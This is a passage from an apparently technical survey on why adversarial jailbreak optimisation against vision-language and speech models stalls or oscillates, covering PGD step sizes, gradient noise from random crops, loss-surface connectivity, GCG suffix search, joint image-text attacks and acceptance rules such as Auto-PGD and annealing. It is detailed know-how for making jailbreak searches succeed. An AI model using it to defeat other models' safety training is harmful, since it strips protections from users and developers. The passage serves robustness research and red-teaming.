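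A yes-or-no verdict from the judge also gives the search little guidance. *Adversarial Style Optimization (2026)*, which trains an image-editing model to produce jailbreaks, calls such a reward far too sparse. It scores refused attempts by how confident the refusal was, so that the search can improve before its first success. This brings back a proxy early in the search, while the model still refuses everything, and the judge scores the answers once the model starts giving them.

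## Why progress is uneven: step size, noisy gradients and the loss surface

Even with a well-chosen objective, the loss rarely falls smoothly. It can zigzag, stay at one level for hundreds of steps, or suddenly jump. The steps may be too long, the function being minimised may change during the attack, or a region of higher loss may separate the current image from a better one. These problems need different remedies.

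### Steps that never get shorter

With sign steps of 1/255 and a budget of 32/255, a pixel pushed in one direction reaches its limit after 32 steps and stays there until its gradient changes sign. As more pixels saturate, progress has to come from pixels that haven't reached their limit and from pixels whose best direction reverses because others have moved. This can take far longer than first reaching the limit. *JECA^2* (2026), which describes an attack on VLMs that detect forged images, uses steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. A pixel can reach its limit in eight steps, but success levelled off only after about 60 iterations. Some of that delay may come from the text side, since the attack also adjusts its prompt vectors after each change to the image.

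Pixels that don't saturate tend to move back and forth around their best value. Suppose a pixel has a value $v$ between 0 and 255 and the loss is $(v - 90.3)^2$, which is lowest at 90.3. In ordinary gradient descent, steps are proportional to the slope, so they shrink as the slope flattens, but sign steps always have the same length. With a step of 1, a pixel starting at 100 moves down to 90, where the slope has changed sign. The next step takes it back to 91, and it alternates between 91 (loss 0.49) and 90 (loss 0.09) for the rest of the run. The step size limits how close the pixel can get to 90.3. With a step of 4, it would alternate between 92 and 88, with losses of 2.89 and 5.29.

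Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, express the problem by rewriting the sign step as an ordinary gradient step with a separate step size for each pixel:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\,g_i$$

As the slope $g_i$ approaches zero, the step size $\alpha/|g_i|$ grows without limit. Proofs that gradient descent converges often require step sizes that shrink.

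A sign step of one brightness level changes each pixel value only slightly, but it changes all of them at once. To a first approximation, the step lowers the loss by $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. With 150,528 values and an average absolute slope of 0.0004, the predicted drop is 0.24. Once the loss is below 0.24, it can't fall by that much, because it can't be negative. At that point, the slopes no longer reliably predict how the loss will change over a full step.

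Bouncing can also block progress that has nothing to do with the bounce. Let $x$ and $y$ be the changes to two pixels, in brightness levels, and let the loss be

$$L(x, y) = 10\,(x+y)^2 + 0.1\,(x-y-20)^2$$

The first term creates a steep-sided valley along the line $x + y = 0$. The second makes the valley floor slope gently down to the minimum at (10, −10). At (1, 0), the slopes in x and y are 16.2 and 23.8. Both are positive, so a sign step of 1 leads to (0, −1). Both slopes are negative there, so the next step returns to (1, 0). The loss stays at 46.1, although its minimum is zero. Each gradient includes the slope along the valley, but that slope is too weak to change either sign.

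If the step is half as long, the search lands on the valley floor at (0.5, −0.5), where the loss is 36.1, and reaches the minimum in 19 more steps. On a loss curve, this would look like a long plateau that suddenly ends. *Broximal Gradient Descent* (2026) reports the same pattern in a training problem whose parameters had to stay inside a box. With steps of a prescribed length, the search swung across a valley and the loss stopped falling. The first step after each halving landed near the bottom, and the search needed seven halvings in 2,500 iterations.

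In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed such oscillation on VLMs while optimising images to make a model give a fixed harmless reply. With a fixed step size, the loss on InternVL-2.5-8B first fell normally, but after 100 to 200 steps it began to swing widely. The attack then alternated between success and failure, so the result depended on when the run stopped. They show this for only five selected examples. They counted a success only if the reply matched the target character for character, which makes small swings more visible than a judge of harmfulness would.

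Tao and colleagues report a larger drop in success for image classifiers, from 37.1% with 2 iterations to 15.5% with 20, but they measured success on a different classifier from the one they attacked. With ten iterations, the same method fooled the attacked classifier 99.7% of the time, so the drop probably comes from fitting the image too closely to that one model. They also describe the step as the budget divided by the number of iterations, which means longer runs take shorter steps. The drop is therefore weak evidence of overshooting.

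Gradient descent without the sign can also bounce across a minimum. If the slope rises by $c$ for every unit of distance from the minimum, a step of $\eta$ times the slope ends farther from the minimum than it started whenever $\eta$ exceeds $2/c$. *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* (2018) gives an example with two minima where $c$ is 4 and 10, so descent can settle in them only with step sizes below 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. A large step size therefore prevents descent from settling in sharp minima, which could help the attack if flat minima make better jailbreak images, as Hao and colleagues believe.

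### When the function itself changes

The examples above use a fixed loss function. When a universal attack draws a new batch at each step, the loss can rise or fall even if the image stays the same. Suppose an image has a loss of 1.0 on half of the 66 target sentences that Qi and colleagues use and 3.0 on the other half. The true average is 2.0, but the average over a batch of 8 will typically differ from it by about 0.33. With a single sentence per step, the recorded loss would jump between 1.0 and 3.0.

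An attack can avoid this noise by using every request at every step. *JPS* (2025), a jailbreak that optimises an image together with a guiding text, sums the loss over its whole batch of requests. However, each round of image optimisation can begin with a different image and guiding text, so the loss surface still changes between rounds. Including more requests also makes the task harder. When Wang and colleagues optimised an image for one, two or three phrasings of a question, the original phrasing got the exact reply every time, but with six phrasings it did so only 92% of the time.

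Changing the target response has a more abrupt effect. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.05 as its first word and "Here" a probability of 0.6, switching the target from "Sure" to "Here" lowers the loss on that token by about 2.5, even though the image is the same. Attacks that update their targets during a run, as Geisler and colleagues do in text models, therefore produce loss values that aren't comparable throughout the run. The mixed objective of Kim and colleagues switches between two losses, so its curve should have two levels.

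Many attacks also randomly crop, shift or resize the image before each step, which is meant to keep the result from depending on exact pixel positions. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this disturbs the gradient. The attack in that paper changes one picture until vision encoders represent it like another, and is not a jailbreak. At each step, it compares a random crop of the first picture with a random crop of the second.

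One experiment held the second picture's crop fixed and compared the gradients from two overlapping crops of the first picture, within the area that both covered. The cosine similarity between these gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, fell below 0.1 as soon as the shared area dropped under 80% of the combined area. When both pictures' crops changed from step to step, the similarity between successive gradients was almost zero.

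Zhao and colleagues trace this to how a vision transformer, the usual type of encoder, cuts an image into square patches on a fixed grid. A small shift moves content across patch borders and changes how the patches influence each other. The gradient is also concentrated in narrow spikes, so two similar patterns of spikes hardly overlap if one is a few pixels off. In ResNet-50, an older type of network without such patches, the gradients stayed consistent when the crops overlapped substantially. Cropping the second picture causes a different disturbance because it changes the goal of the search.

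Averaging helps because the crops have something in common. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient from one crop as $\mu + \xi$, where $\mu$ is the average over all crops and $\xi$ is peculiar to that crop. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single gradient and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the peculiar parts, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

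The useful direction that crops share is already in $\mu$, so the second term can only be shared error, not the shared direction they describe. For crops drawn independently, this term should be close to zero, so ten crops reduce the variance to about a tenth.

In this model, two single-crop gradients with a similarity of 0.02 each have a similarity of about 0.14 with the common direction $\mu$, so an attack can make progress even though its successive gradients look unrelated. Averaging ten crops should raise the similarity between successive gradients from 0.02 to about 0.17. Each step then needs ten forward and backward passes. Zhao and colleagues measured a similarity of around 0.2 with ten crops, close to the predicted value, although their improved method also keeps the goal steadier. They report that ten crops already improve the search and that a hundred improve it further.

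Randomness can affect whole runs as well as single steps. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* attacked language models by optimising vectors placed in front of the request, and found that the results across five random seeds were "curiously sensitive to randomness".

### Hills between successful images

Two runs from different starting points usually end at different images, so successful images may be isolated from one another. If each one were in its own small basin of the loss surface, a search that entered the wrong region would have to increase the loss to get out.

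Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps from random starting points near the same picture, with the same harmful request and target response. They took two successful images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and measured the loss at images between them. Along the straight line between the two, each pixel changes gradually from its value in $x_1$ to its value in $x_2$. Both ends lie within the budget, so every image on the line does too.

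They also looked for a way around, using a curve whose shape depends on a third image $x_c$:

$$\phi(u) = (1-u)^2 x_1 + 2u(1-u)\,x_c + u^2 x_2$$

As $u$ goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and bends towards $x_c$. At each step of the optimisation, they picked a random $u$, computed the loss of the image at that point, and used its gradient to adjust $x_c$. Finally they tried 21 evenly spaced images on each path:

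| Path | Highest loss | Successful images |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.26 | 12 of 21 |
| Optimised curve | 0.0001 | 21 of 21 |

If the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole target response, as in the paper's formula, the target's probability falls to about 0.5% near the middle of the line but stays at 99.99% or above along the curve.

A two-dimensional example shows how both results can hold. The function $(x^2 + y^2 - 1)^2$ has a hill at the centre and a ring-shaped valley around it. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) both have a loss of zero. The straight line between them crosses the top of the hill, where the loss is 1, but the loss stays at zero along the ring. A barrier on the straight line is therefore poor evidence that two minima are isolated, and for this pair of images the curve shows that they are connected.

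Most failures on the straight line were in its middle part. If they form one block around the midpoint, each image could move about a quarter of the way towards the other and still succeed, so these successful images aren't isolated points either.

One model and two endpoints can't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreak images in general form a connected region. Other pairs might have no low-loss path between them, especially pairs made from different pictures or for different requests. The curve is also very flexible, because $x_c$ has as many adjustable values as an image. Its midpoint is half $x_c$ and a quarter of each endpoint, so fitting the curve resembles running a new attack at the midpoint. The optimisation would find a low-loss path whenever successful images are common enough.

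The experiment also starts from two images that already work, so it doesn't test the loss surface between an ordinary picture and the first success, where most stalls happen. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the curve from their full attack cut its success on Qwen3-VL from 74.56% to 28.65%. That fits their explanation, but optimising a whole range of images also favours areas where the loss stays low all around, which could help even if the successful images fell into many separate regions.

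The shape of the loss surface also depends on the objective. For the same model, the semantic loss of Cui and colleagues gave a smoother surface than the usual loss.

### Telling the causes apart

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of image classifiers, uses two measurements that help to diagnose a flat curve. One is the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive steps. The other, rewritten here for an attack that lowers the loss, is

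$$G(x) = \sum_i |g_i|\left(\varepsilon + \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,(x_i - x_i^{(0)})\right)$$

$G$ is the largest fall in the loss that the current gradient predicts anywhere within the budget. A pixel adds nothing to the sum if its slope is zero or if it is already at the limit towards which the gradient pushes it. When $G$ is close to zero, small changes to the image within the budget can lower the loss only slightly. When $G$ is large but the loss has stopped falling, the gradient still predicts an improvement that the steps are not achieving.

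Together with the loss curve, the two measurements separate most cases:

| Cause | Loss curve | Successive gradients | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps too long | Falls, then zigzags around one level | Often strongly opposed | Halve the step and see whether the zigzag narrows |
| Saturated pixels | Flattens smoothly | Similar | $G$ is close to zero |
| Random requests or crops | Jitters from the first step | Nearly unrelated | Score saved images on one fixed set |
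| New target or guiding text | Jumps once, then continues from a new level | Change at the jump | Score the same image under both objectives |
| Poor local minimum | Flattens, and shorter steps don't help | Little information, as the slopes are tiny | Restart from other points |

In the valley example, the two alternating gradients have a similarity of −0.93. Random crops bring the similarity close to zero even on a smooth surface, so a low value alone doesn't prove that the surface is rugged. Real runs can combine several of these causes, and conflict between the gradients of two objectives can also flatten the curve.

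### Momentum and shorter steps

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones. In a common version, each new gradient is first divided by the sum of its absolute values:

$$m^{(s+1)} = \beta\,m^{(s)} + \frac{g^{(s)}}{\lVert g^{(s)} \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(s)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{(s+1)})\right)$$

In the valley example, the two alternating gradients average to (−3.8, 3.8). The steep parts cancel, leaving a vector that points along the valley floor. Random noise cancels in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues use a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step, which reduces the variance of independent noise by a factor of 19 without any extra passes. They describe it as replaying the gradients of earlier crops, but those gradients were computed on earlier images and may be out of date.

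However, momentum doesn't shorten a sign step, and Wang and colleagues saw the same late oscillation with and without it. They compared PGD with and without momentum on four VLMs and two sets of questions. For the question used in the optimisation, momentum raised the success rate in two of the eight comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. Most of the changes were small. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum against image classifiers for 1,000 iterations, with fixed steps ranging from twice the budget to a hundredth of it. At every step size, the loss levelled off short of the value reached by a search with shrinking steps.

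Very short steps from the start would avoid large oscillations, but they are slow. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD on a simple, very wide network ends on the edge of the budget. The end point's distance from a local minimum is at most proportional to the square root of the step size, and the number of steps needed is at most proportional to the inverse square of the step size. To halve the guaranteed distance, an attacker would need steps a quarter as long and might need sixteen times as many. Most schedules therefore begin with long steps and shorten them later.

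Wang and colleagues start with a step size of 1/255 on most models and divide it by ten every 100 iterations. On InternVL-2.5, this schedule raised their full attack's success rate from 90.0% to 100% for the original question and from 74.7% to 99.6% for unrelated questions. This is the clearest evidence that a step-size schedule helps on a VLM, although it comes from one model and one harmless target response. Saving the best image found so far would probably also have prevented some of the failures with a fixed step size.

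Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size according to the progress of the run. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks the loss at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check improved the loss, the step is too long and the method halves it. Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 classifiers, but the average gain was small. The most consistently strong fixed-step version left 54.84% of images correctly classified, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. A well-chosen fixed step can evidently perform almost as well as a good schedule, at least on classifiers.

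Tao and colleagues shorten the step separately for each pixel. A pixel moves by the full step only when its momentum is larger than ever before, and by proportionally less when its momentum is smaller. As printed, their algorithm would hardly move the image, because it limits a multiplier to 1 while the normalised gradients average only a few millionths, so their code presumably scales the gradients differently. Their proof that the method converges assumes that the loss stays low along a straight line between any two low points. Zhang and colleagues found a loss of 5.26 between two successful images on Qwen3-VL, so its loss surface does not meet this condition. When Tao and colleagues tested models that match images with captions, fixed steps already made the attacked model fail almost every time, so the gains they report there come mainly from other models.

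Varying the step size at random can also break a cycle. *WITCHcraft* (2019) draws a separate step length for each pixel, between zero and twice the usual step, so that the search doesn't easily get trapped between two points. Results for the Adam optimiser are mixed. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, an attack that uses Adam beat PGD on all four VLMs with one set of questions but on only one VLM with a second set. With the second set, its success rate on InternVL-2.5 was 44.6%, against 92.0% for PGD.

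Attacks still differ in how they set the step size. *PrivMark* (2026), which alters images to stop VLMs from revealing private details in them, combines momentum with a step that shrinks along a cosine curve. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) uses a fixed step of 0.5/255 for up to 500 steps. At its smallest budget, 1/255, this step size leaves each pixel at most five possible values.

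A shrinking step also makes the loss curve harder to interpret, because it flattens the curve whether or not the search has found a minimum. Under Wang and colleagues' schedule, with a starting step of 1/255, no pixel can change by more than ten brightness levels in the second hundred steps, or by more than one in the last hundred, so a flat curve at the end may only mean that the image has almost stopped changing.

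## Searching over text, and over text and image together

Each edit in a search over text replaces a whole token, so the search can't take shorter steps, and the loss changes in jumps.

One way around this is to let each position in the prompt hold a mixture of tokens, say 70% of one and 30% of another. The attack adjusts the percentages by gradient descent and at the end keeps the token with the largest share. But a mixture can have a low loss even when none of its tokens does alone, and then rounding to a single token raises the loss again. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested two older methods that search continuously and finish with whole tokens. Neither made Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat produce any of 100 target strings exactly.

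### How GCG uses the gradient

Their own method, GCG, keeps whole tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to decide which swaps are worth testing. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ that of a possible replacement, the estimated loss after the swap is

$$L(e_v) \approx L(e_i) + \nabla L(e_i)\cdot(e_v - e_i)$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 640,000 possible swaps. GCG shortlists the 256 most promising tokens at each position, draws 512 swaps at random from the resulting 5,120, and runs each one through the model to get its exact loss. It then makes the swap with the lowest loss. The draw is uniform, so a token's rank within the shortlist does not affect its chance of being tried.

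An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there. With the same number of forward passes, AutoPrompt produced 25% of the target strings on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2, while GCG produced 88% and 57%.

### When the estimate ranks a bad swap first

The estimate treats the loss as a flat slope, and a swap can land a long way from where the slope was measured. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the current token sits at (0, 0), and the loss is $(u-1)^2 + v^2$. The current loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0), so the estimate favours tokens with a large $u$. Here are three candidates, with the cosine between each move and the downhill direction:

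| Token | Embedding | Cosine | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | 0.83 | −5 | 8 |
| B | (1, 0.2) | 0.98 | −1 | 0.04 |
| C | (0.4, 0) | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

Token A ranks first with a predicted loss below zero, which is impossible, and swapping it in would make the loss eight times worse. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes HotFlip, an older method, as taking the top-ranked token, so HotFlip would choose A. If GCG tested all three tokens, it would waste one forward pass on A and choose B. The ranking harms GCG's search only when tokens like A fill the shortlist and leave B out.

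In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) blame the estimate for mixing direction with distance. Their method first keeps the tokens whose direction from the current token is closest to downhill, then favours the more distant ones. If limited to two tokens, it would keep B and C and favour B. It wouldn't help against a token at (4, 0), which lies exactly downhill but has a true loss of 9. *GlitchMiner*, a search for tokens that models mishandle, instead considers only tokens near the current one, where a linear estimate is most accurate.

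It's not clear how much bad ranking matters in practice. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GCG broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54% of requests, and TAO-Attack broke it on 100%. But I-GCG also reached 100%, and it keeps GCG's ranking while changing the target responses, the starting suffix and the number of tokens swapped at once.

### Stuck suffixes and the cost of a step

A suffix is at a local optimum for this kind of search when no single swap lowers the loss. For example, a two-token suffix might have a loss of 1.0 for "red red", 0.2 for "blue blue", and 1.5 for "red blue" or "blue red". Changing "red red" to "blue blue" one token at a time then raises the loss before lowering it. GCG can make the first swap because it adopts the best swap in the batch even if the loss rises, but in a 20-token suffix the better solution may be several bad swaps away. A pixel step has less trouble with this because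 it changes all the values together.

GCG's loss curve can flatten before the search reaches a local optimum, since each step tests fewer than 0.1% of the possible swaps. Results from Zou and colleagues give better evidence that searches miss existing solutions. On Llama-2, suffixes they optimised for one request at a time worked on 56% of requests, while a single suffix optimised on 25 requests together worked on 84% of 100 new ones. A suffix that works on many requests is a solution for each of them, so the individual searches must have missed many solutions. Some of those searches may have reached a low loss without producing a harmful answer.

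The starting point also matters. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) uses GCG's swaps to search for text that strongly activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, rather than to jailbreak it. Prompts optimised in parallel often ended with very different losses, so the method keeps several groups of prompts and limits competition between them. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks by making several short GCG runs and continuing selected ones.

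Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, suspect that some suffixes are too short, and lengthen them when progress stays stuck. They report success on every test request across 40 language models with an average suffix of 7.34 tokens, so length was probably not the usual obstacle. Their default optimiser adjusts the suffix continuously, which suggests that the failures of 2023 were not inherent to continuous search. However, they also refresh the target response and adapt the schedule, and they judge success with much the same scoring system they use to select targets.

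Text attacks take far more computation than image attacks because they have to check many candidate swaps. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, a PGD step on one image and one target takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and a GCG step takes about 515. Running the candidates in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the computation. Qi and colleagues measured a text-to-image ratio of only about twelve, so their text attack presumably tested far fewer swaps per step. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a prediction of the gradient that takes less computation, but still checks the candidates exactly. With 512 candidates, this removes less than 1% of the computation, so it can save much only when there are few candidates.

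### Changing two inputs at once

A VLM attack can change the image and the text together, which gives the search more freedom but also lets the two changes interfere. Let $x$ be the change to the image and $y$ the change to the text, both starting at zero, and let the loss be $(x+y-1)^2$. If one is held fixed at zero, the best move for the other is +1. If both make that move at once, they overshoot, and the loss is 1 again. The next step takes both back to zero, and the cycle repeats.

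Alternating updates avoid this. Updating $x$ first brings the loss to zero, so $y$ doesn't need to change. But the whole change is then made to whichever input is updated first, although changing the other would have worked equally well. Simultaneous steps of half the length would split the change evenly, with both inputs ending at 0.5.

*JECA^2* alternates between updating its image and prompt vectors because they depend on each other, and updating them simultaneously can be unstable. *GhostPrompt* (2026) also alternates, but its image steps make the attack harder instead of easier. Its text steps then look for a suffix that works anyway, so that the suffix doesn't depend on one picture. The loss in such a run should rise during the image steps and fall during the text steps, even when the attack is going well.

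Other attacks finish one input before starting on the other. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first optimises a universal image with the text left empty. A language model then rewrites each request in response to failed attempts. For requests about illegal activity, the combined attack succeeded 59.04% of the time on MiniGPT-4, compared with 13.71% for Qi and colleagues' image-only attack. Part of the gain probably comes from the repeated attempts, which the image-only attack doesn't make.

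In a joint attack, the changes to the suffix and the image can also work against each other, as in the example above. This conflict can't show up as a negative cosine between the two gradients, because they have different coordinates and there is no angle between them to measure. *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) can remove the parts of an image gradient that oppose guidance from a text target because both signals act on the same pixels.

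### What happened with speech and text

The most detailed study of a joint search uses sound instead of images. In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) attacked models that take speech and text and reply in text. They combined GCG on a suffix with PGD on a recording, optimising both for 1,000 steps on eight harmful requests. They then tested the result on 480 other requests and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. They attacked Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2 Audio, Qwen2.5 Omni and Gemma 3N, each with four starting recordings (an audiobook, two samples of conversation and a piece of music) and five random seeds.

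Sound alone was consistently weaker than text alone. A 16-token suffix succeeded 90.9% of the time on Qwen2 Audio and 59% on Qwen2.5 Omni, but a 64-token suffix succeeded only 3% of the time on Gemma 3N. Krishnan and colleagues report that the joint attack had an advantage of 1.5 to 20 times. Such ratios mostly reflect the baseline. A rate of 90.9% can't rise by more than a factor of 1.1, while going from 3% to 60% would be a factor of 20. On Gemma 3N, the joint attack reached high success rates only when it started from music.

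To find out which input drove the optimization, they compared the sizes of the text and sound gradients, dividing each by its number of values. The text gradient was larger early on, then shrank relative to the sound gradient. The loss also dropped sharply at first, as in a text-only run, then fell slowly, as in a sound-only run.

They conclude that the attack updates the text first, but their algorithm changes both inputs at every step. The sound's step has a fixed length before clipping, regardless of its gradient's size, and the ratio also depends on the units used for each input. The loss curves are better evidence that changes to the text produce most of the attack's early progress.

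This suggested a version that needs less compute. It optimises the suffix without any sound for 1,000 steps, then freezes the suffix and optimises the recording for another 1,000. The loss levelled off within a few hundred steps of the text search and began falling again when the sound search started, so the stall was a limit of searching over text alone.

The success rate was on average about 10% lower than for the joint attack, and the gap shrank with longer suffixes. With eight suffix tokens and four seconds of sound, computing time fell by a factor of four to six because the model no longer had to process the recording for every candidate suffix. The joint attack might also be able to reduce its computing time somewhat, because software can reuse the model's work on the recording across candidates when the recording comes before the suffix.

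Sometimes the sequential version did better, by 20% on Gemma 3N with conversational speech under the best conditions. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that opposing gradients are the cause but didn't test this. In early trials on Qwen2 Audio, the joint attack hardly improved on text alone. They assumed that the text was overpowering the sound, and shortening the suffix made the sound's contribution visible. But a shorter suffix also fails more often, which gives the sound more failures to fix, so this doesn't prove that the text had been suppressing it.

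The text-only, sound-only and joint attacks also left clearly different traces in the model's last layer. A simple classifier using two numbers could tell the three attacks and the unattacked input apart with 99% accuracy. The traces may only reflect differences between the inputs, since successful and failed joint attacks did not separate clearly. The sound-only attack also moved the internal vectors further from normal than the text-only attack did, even though it was the weaker attack.

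The saving in computation should carry over to images, because a joint attack on a VLM also has to test every candidate suffix alongside the image. The size of the saving will depend on how many vectors the image takes up. The finding that text is easier to optimise than sound is less likely to carry over, because Qi and colleagues found images easier to optimise than text on MiniGPT-4.

Krishnan and colleagues also allowed the sound to change by only 0.001, about 0.05% of a normal waveform's range, whereas an image budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the pixel range. The speech encoder may weaken the changes further, and GCG tested just 32 candidates per step. With a looser budget on the continuous input, changing the image might well produce most of the early progress, and a sequential attack on a VLM might do better by starting with the image.

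### Replacing the gradient with a second model

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection* (CVPR 2026), Pi, Yang and colleagues argue that suffix searches on VLMs stall because gradient estimates over tokens give too little guidance. Their method compares the target model's next-token predictions with those of a language model that lacks safety training. A token scores highly if its probability is high under the second model and low under the target, which they take as a sign that safety training has suppressed it. As in GCG, the method uses this score only to propose tokens, then chooses between the resulting suffixes by their loss on the target model. When the suffix stops improving, the method adds a short phrase to the image and then resumes optimizing the suffix.

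According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the full method succeeded on 100% of 50 requests on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP and 98% on LLaVA, compared with 78%, 34% and 50% for GCG. On MiniGPT-4, the average time per request fell from 232 to 101 seconds. An ablation on a different benchmark shows which parts contributed:

| Version tested on MiniGPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original request | 11.59% |
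| Image phrase only | 31.68% |
| Suffix only | 87.43% |
| Both | 96.37% |

Most of the success comes from the suffix, and the image phrase adds nine percentage points. In the loss curves, text-only runs stall early, while the full method gets the loss falling again. Krishnan and colleagues saw the same effect when they added sound to stalled text searches. In both cases, a second input lowered the loss after single-token swaps had stopped lowering it.

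The evidence for the new signal itself is weaker. In their supplement, Pi and colleagues compare seven ways of scoring tokens, and all seven reached 98% or 100% success, a difference of one request in 50. Their times ranged from 101 seconds for the chosen score to 303 for one based on how likely the target model was to refuse. Smaller differences in time mean little, because changing only how long the second model had trained moved the average on LLaVA between 372 and 589 seconds, with no consistent trend.

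None of the seven scores uses the gradient. The comparison with GCG also changes the image, so it can't isolate the effect of the signal either. A direct test would rank tokens by gradient within the same search, with the same number of candidates and no image phrase. Without that test, we can't rule out that much of the success comes from checking the exact loss of every candidate, regardless of which score is used to choose them.

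## Rules for keeping, shrinking or rejecting a step

An acceptance rule determines whether an attack keeps the new image or suffix computed from the gradient, moves part of the way towards it, or rejects it. Plain PGD, the method Qi and colleagues use, keeps every new image and, in its simplest form, returns the last one. This adds no computation to a step, but a run that swings between good and bad images can end on a bad one.

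### Returning the best image

An attack can return the image with the lowest loss instead of the last one. This adds almost no computation or memory, because PGD already computes the loss at every image and only has to store one extra image. It helps when the last image is worse than an earlier one, but it doesn't change the search, so steps that jump back and forth across a valley in the loss will continue to do so.

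With random batches, the lowest recorded loss can also result from luck. In the earlier example, an image has a loss of 1.0 on half of the 66 target sentences and 3.0 on the other half, for an average of 2.0. About one in 400 random batches of 8 contains only sentences with the lower loss. Over 5,000 steps, this would happen about 12 times even if the image never improved, so the lowest recorded loss would be 1.0.

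Scoring saved images on all 66 sentences removes this error. If the attack saves an image every 100 steps, the check takes 3,300 forward passes. The run itself takes the equivalent of about 120,000, counting a backward pass as two forward passes, so the check adds less than 3% to the compute. Even a correctly measured loss is only a proxy for harmful answers, as MLAI's results showed.

### Going back and halving the step

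Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD attack halves the step size when too few steps improve the loss. Whenever it does so, it also returns to the best image found so far and continues from there. Shorter steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best image.

Counting improvements doesn't detect every cycle. If the loss keeps repeating the sequence 4, 3, 2, 1, three quarters of the steps improve it, which is just enough to pass the test, but the loss never falls below 1. Auto-PGD therefore also halves the step when a whole period passes without a new best loss, unless the previous check had already halved it.

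The checks come after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the run. With a budget of 32/255, the step starts at 64 brightness levels and can shrink to a quarter of a level after eight halvings. The starting step is twice the budget, so it can move a pixel from one limit to the other. Croce and Hein made the first period long so that the attack could use these large steps to look for good regions before refining. When they allowed more iterations, the loss improved more slowly at first but ended at a better value.

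Each step still needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the search discards work when it goes back and can waste steps before the next check. In the valley example from the discussion of step size, the search alternates between (1, 0) and (0, −1) without improving the loss. The first check would halve the step and free the search, but in a run of 1,000 steps that check comes at step 220.

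Shrinking the step isn't always right. Auto-PGD did worse than fixed steps mainly on classifiers whose defences had made the gradients uninformative, and the longest fixed step worked best on those classifiers.

For universal images, random batches make the test largely unreliable. In the example with 66 sentences, the losses on two successive batches typically differ by 0.47 by chance. If each step truly lowers the loss by 0.01, only about 51% of steps will appear to improve it. Auto-PGD would then halve the step size at almost every check, whether or not it was too large, and so behave much like a fixed schedule. An attack could avoid this by scoring the old and new images on the same batch, which takes one more forward pass per step, or about a third more computation.

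### Choosing among several proposals

GCG, the search over text suffixes, tests a batch of swaps and keeps the best one, even if it doesn't improve on the current suffix. Testing the swaps guards against bad gradient estimates but needs a forward pass for every candidate. If GCG accepted only improvements, the loss could never rise, but the search would stay at the first suffix that no single swap improves.

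An image attack could choose among several step lengths in the same way. From (1, 0) in the valley example, sign steps of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 lead to losses of 126.1, 46.1, 36.1 and 38.6. The attack would immediately choose 0.5 and reach the valley floor. From there it could switch to steps of 2 and reach the minimum in six more steps, whereas fixed steps of 0.5 need nineteen. Testing four lengths raises the compute per step from about three forward passes to seven, so it reduces total compute only if it saves more than half of the steps.

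Zou and colleagues' GCG attack also applies a kind of acceptance rule to the objective. The universal version begins with one request and adds the next only after the suffix works on all the current ones. This keeps the early search simple, but the total loss jumps each time the attack succeeds and adds a request.

### Accepting some worse candidates

Simulated annealing keeps every improvement and sometimes keeps a candidate that is worse. If the candidate raises the loss by $\Delta$, the probability of keeping it is

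$$P(\text{keep}) = \exp(-\Delta/T)$$

where $T$ is a temperature that falls during the run. Changing "red red" to "red blue" in the earlier two-token example raises the loss by 0.5, before a further swap to "blue blue" lowers it to 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, annealing accepts that first swap 37% of the time. At 0.1, it does so 0.7% of the time.

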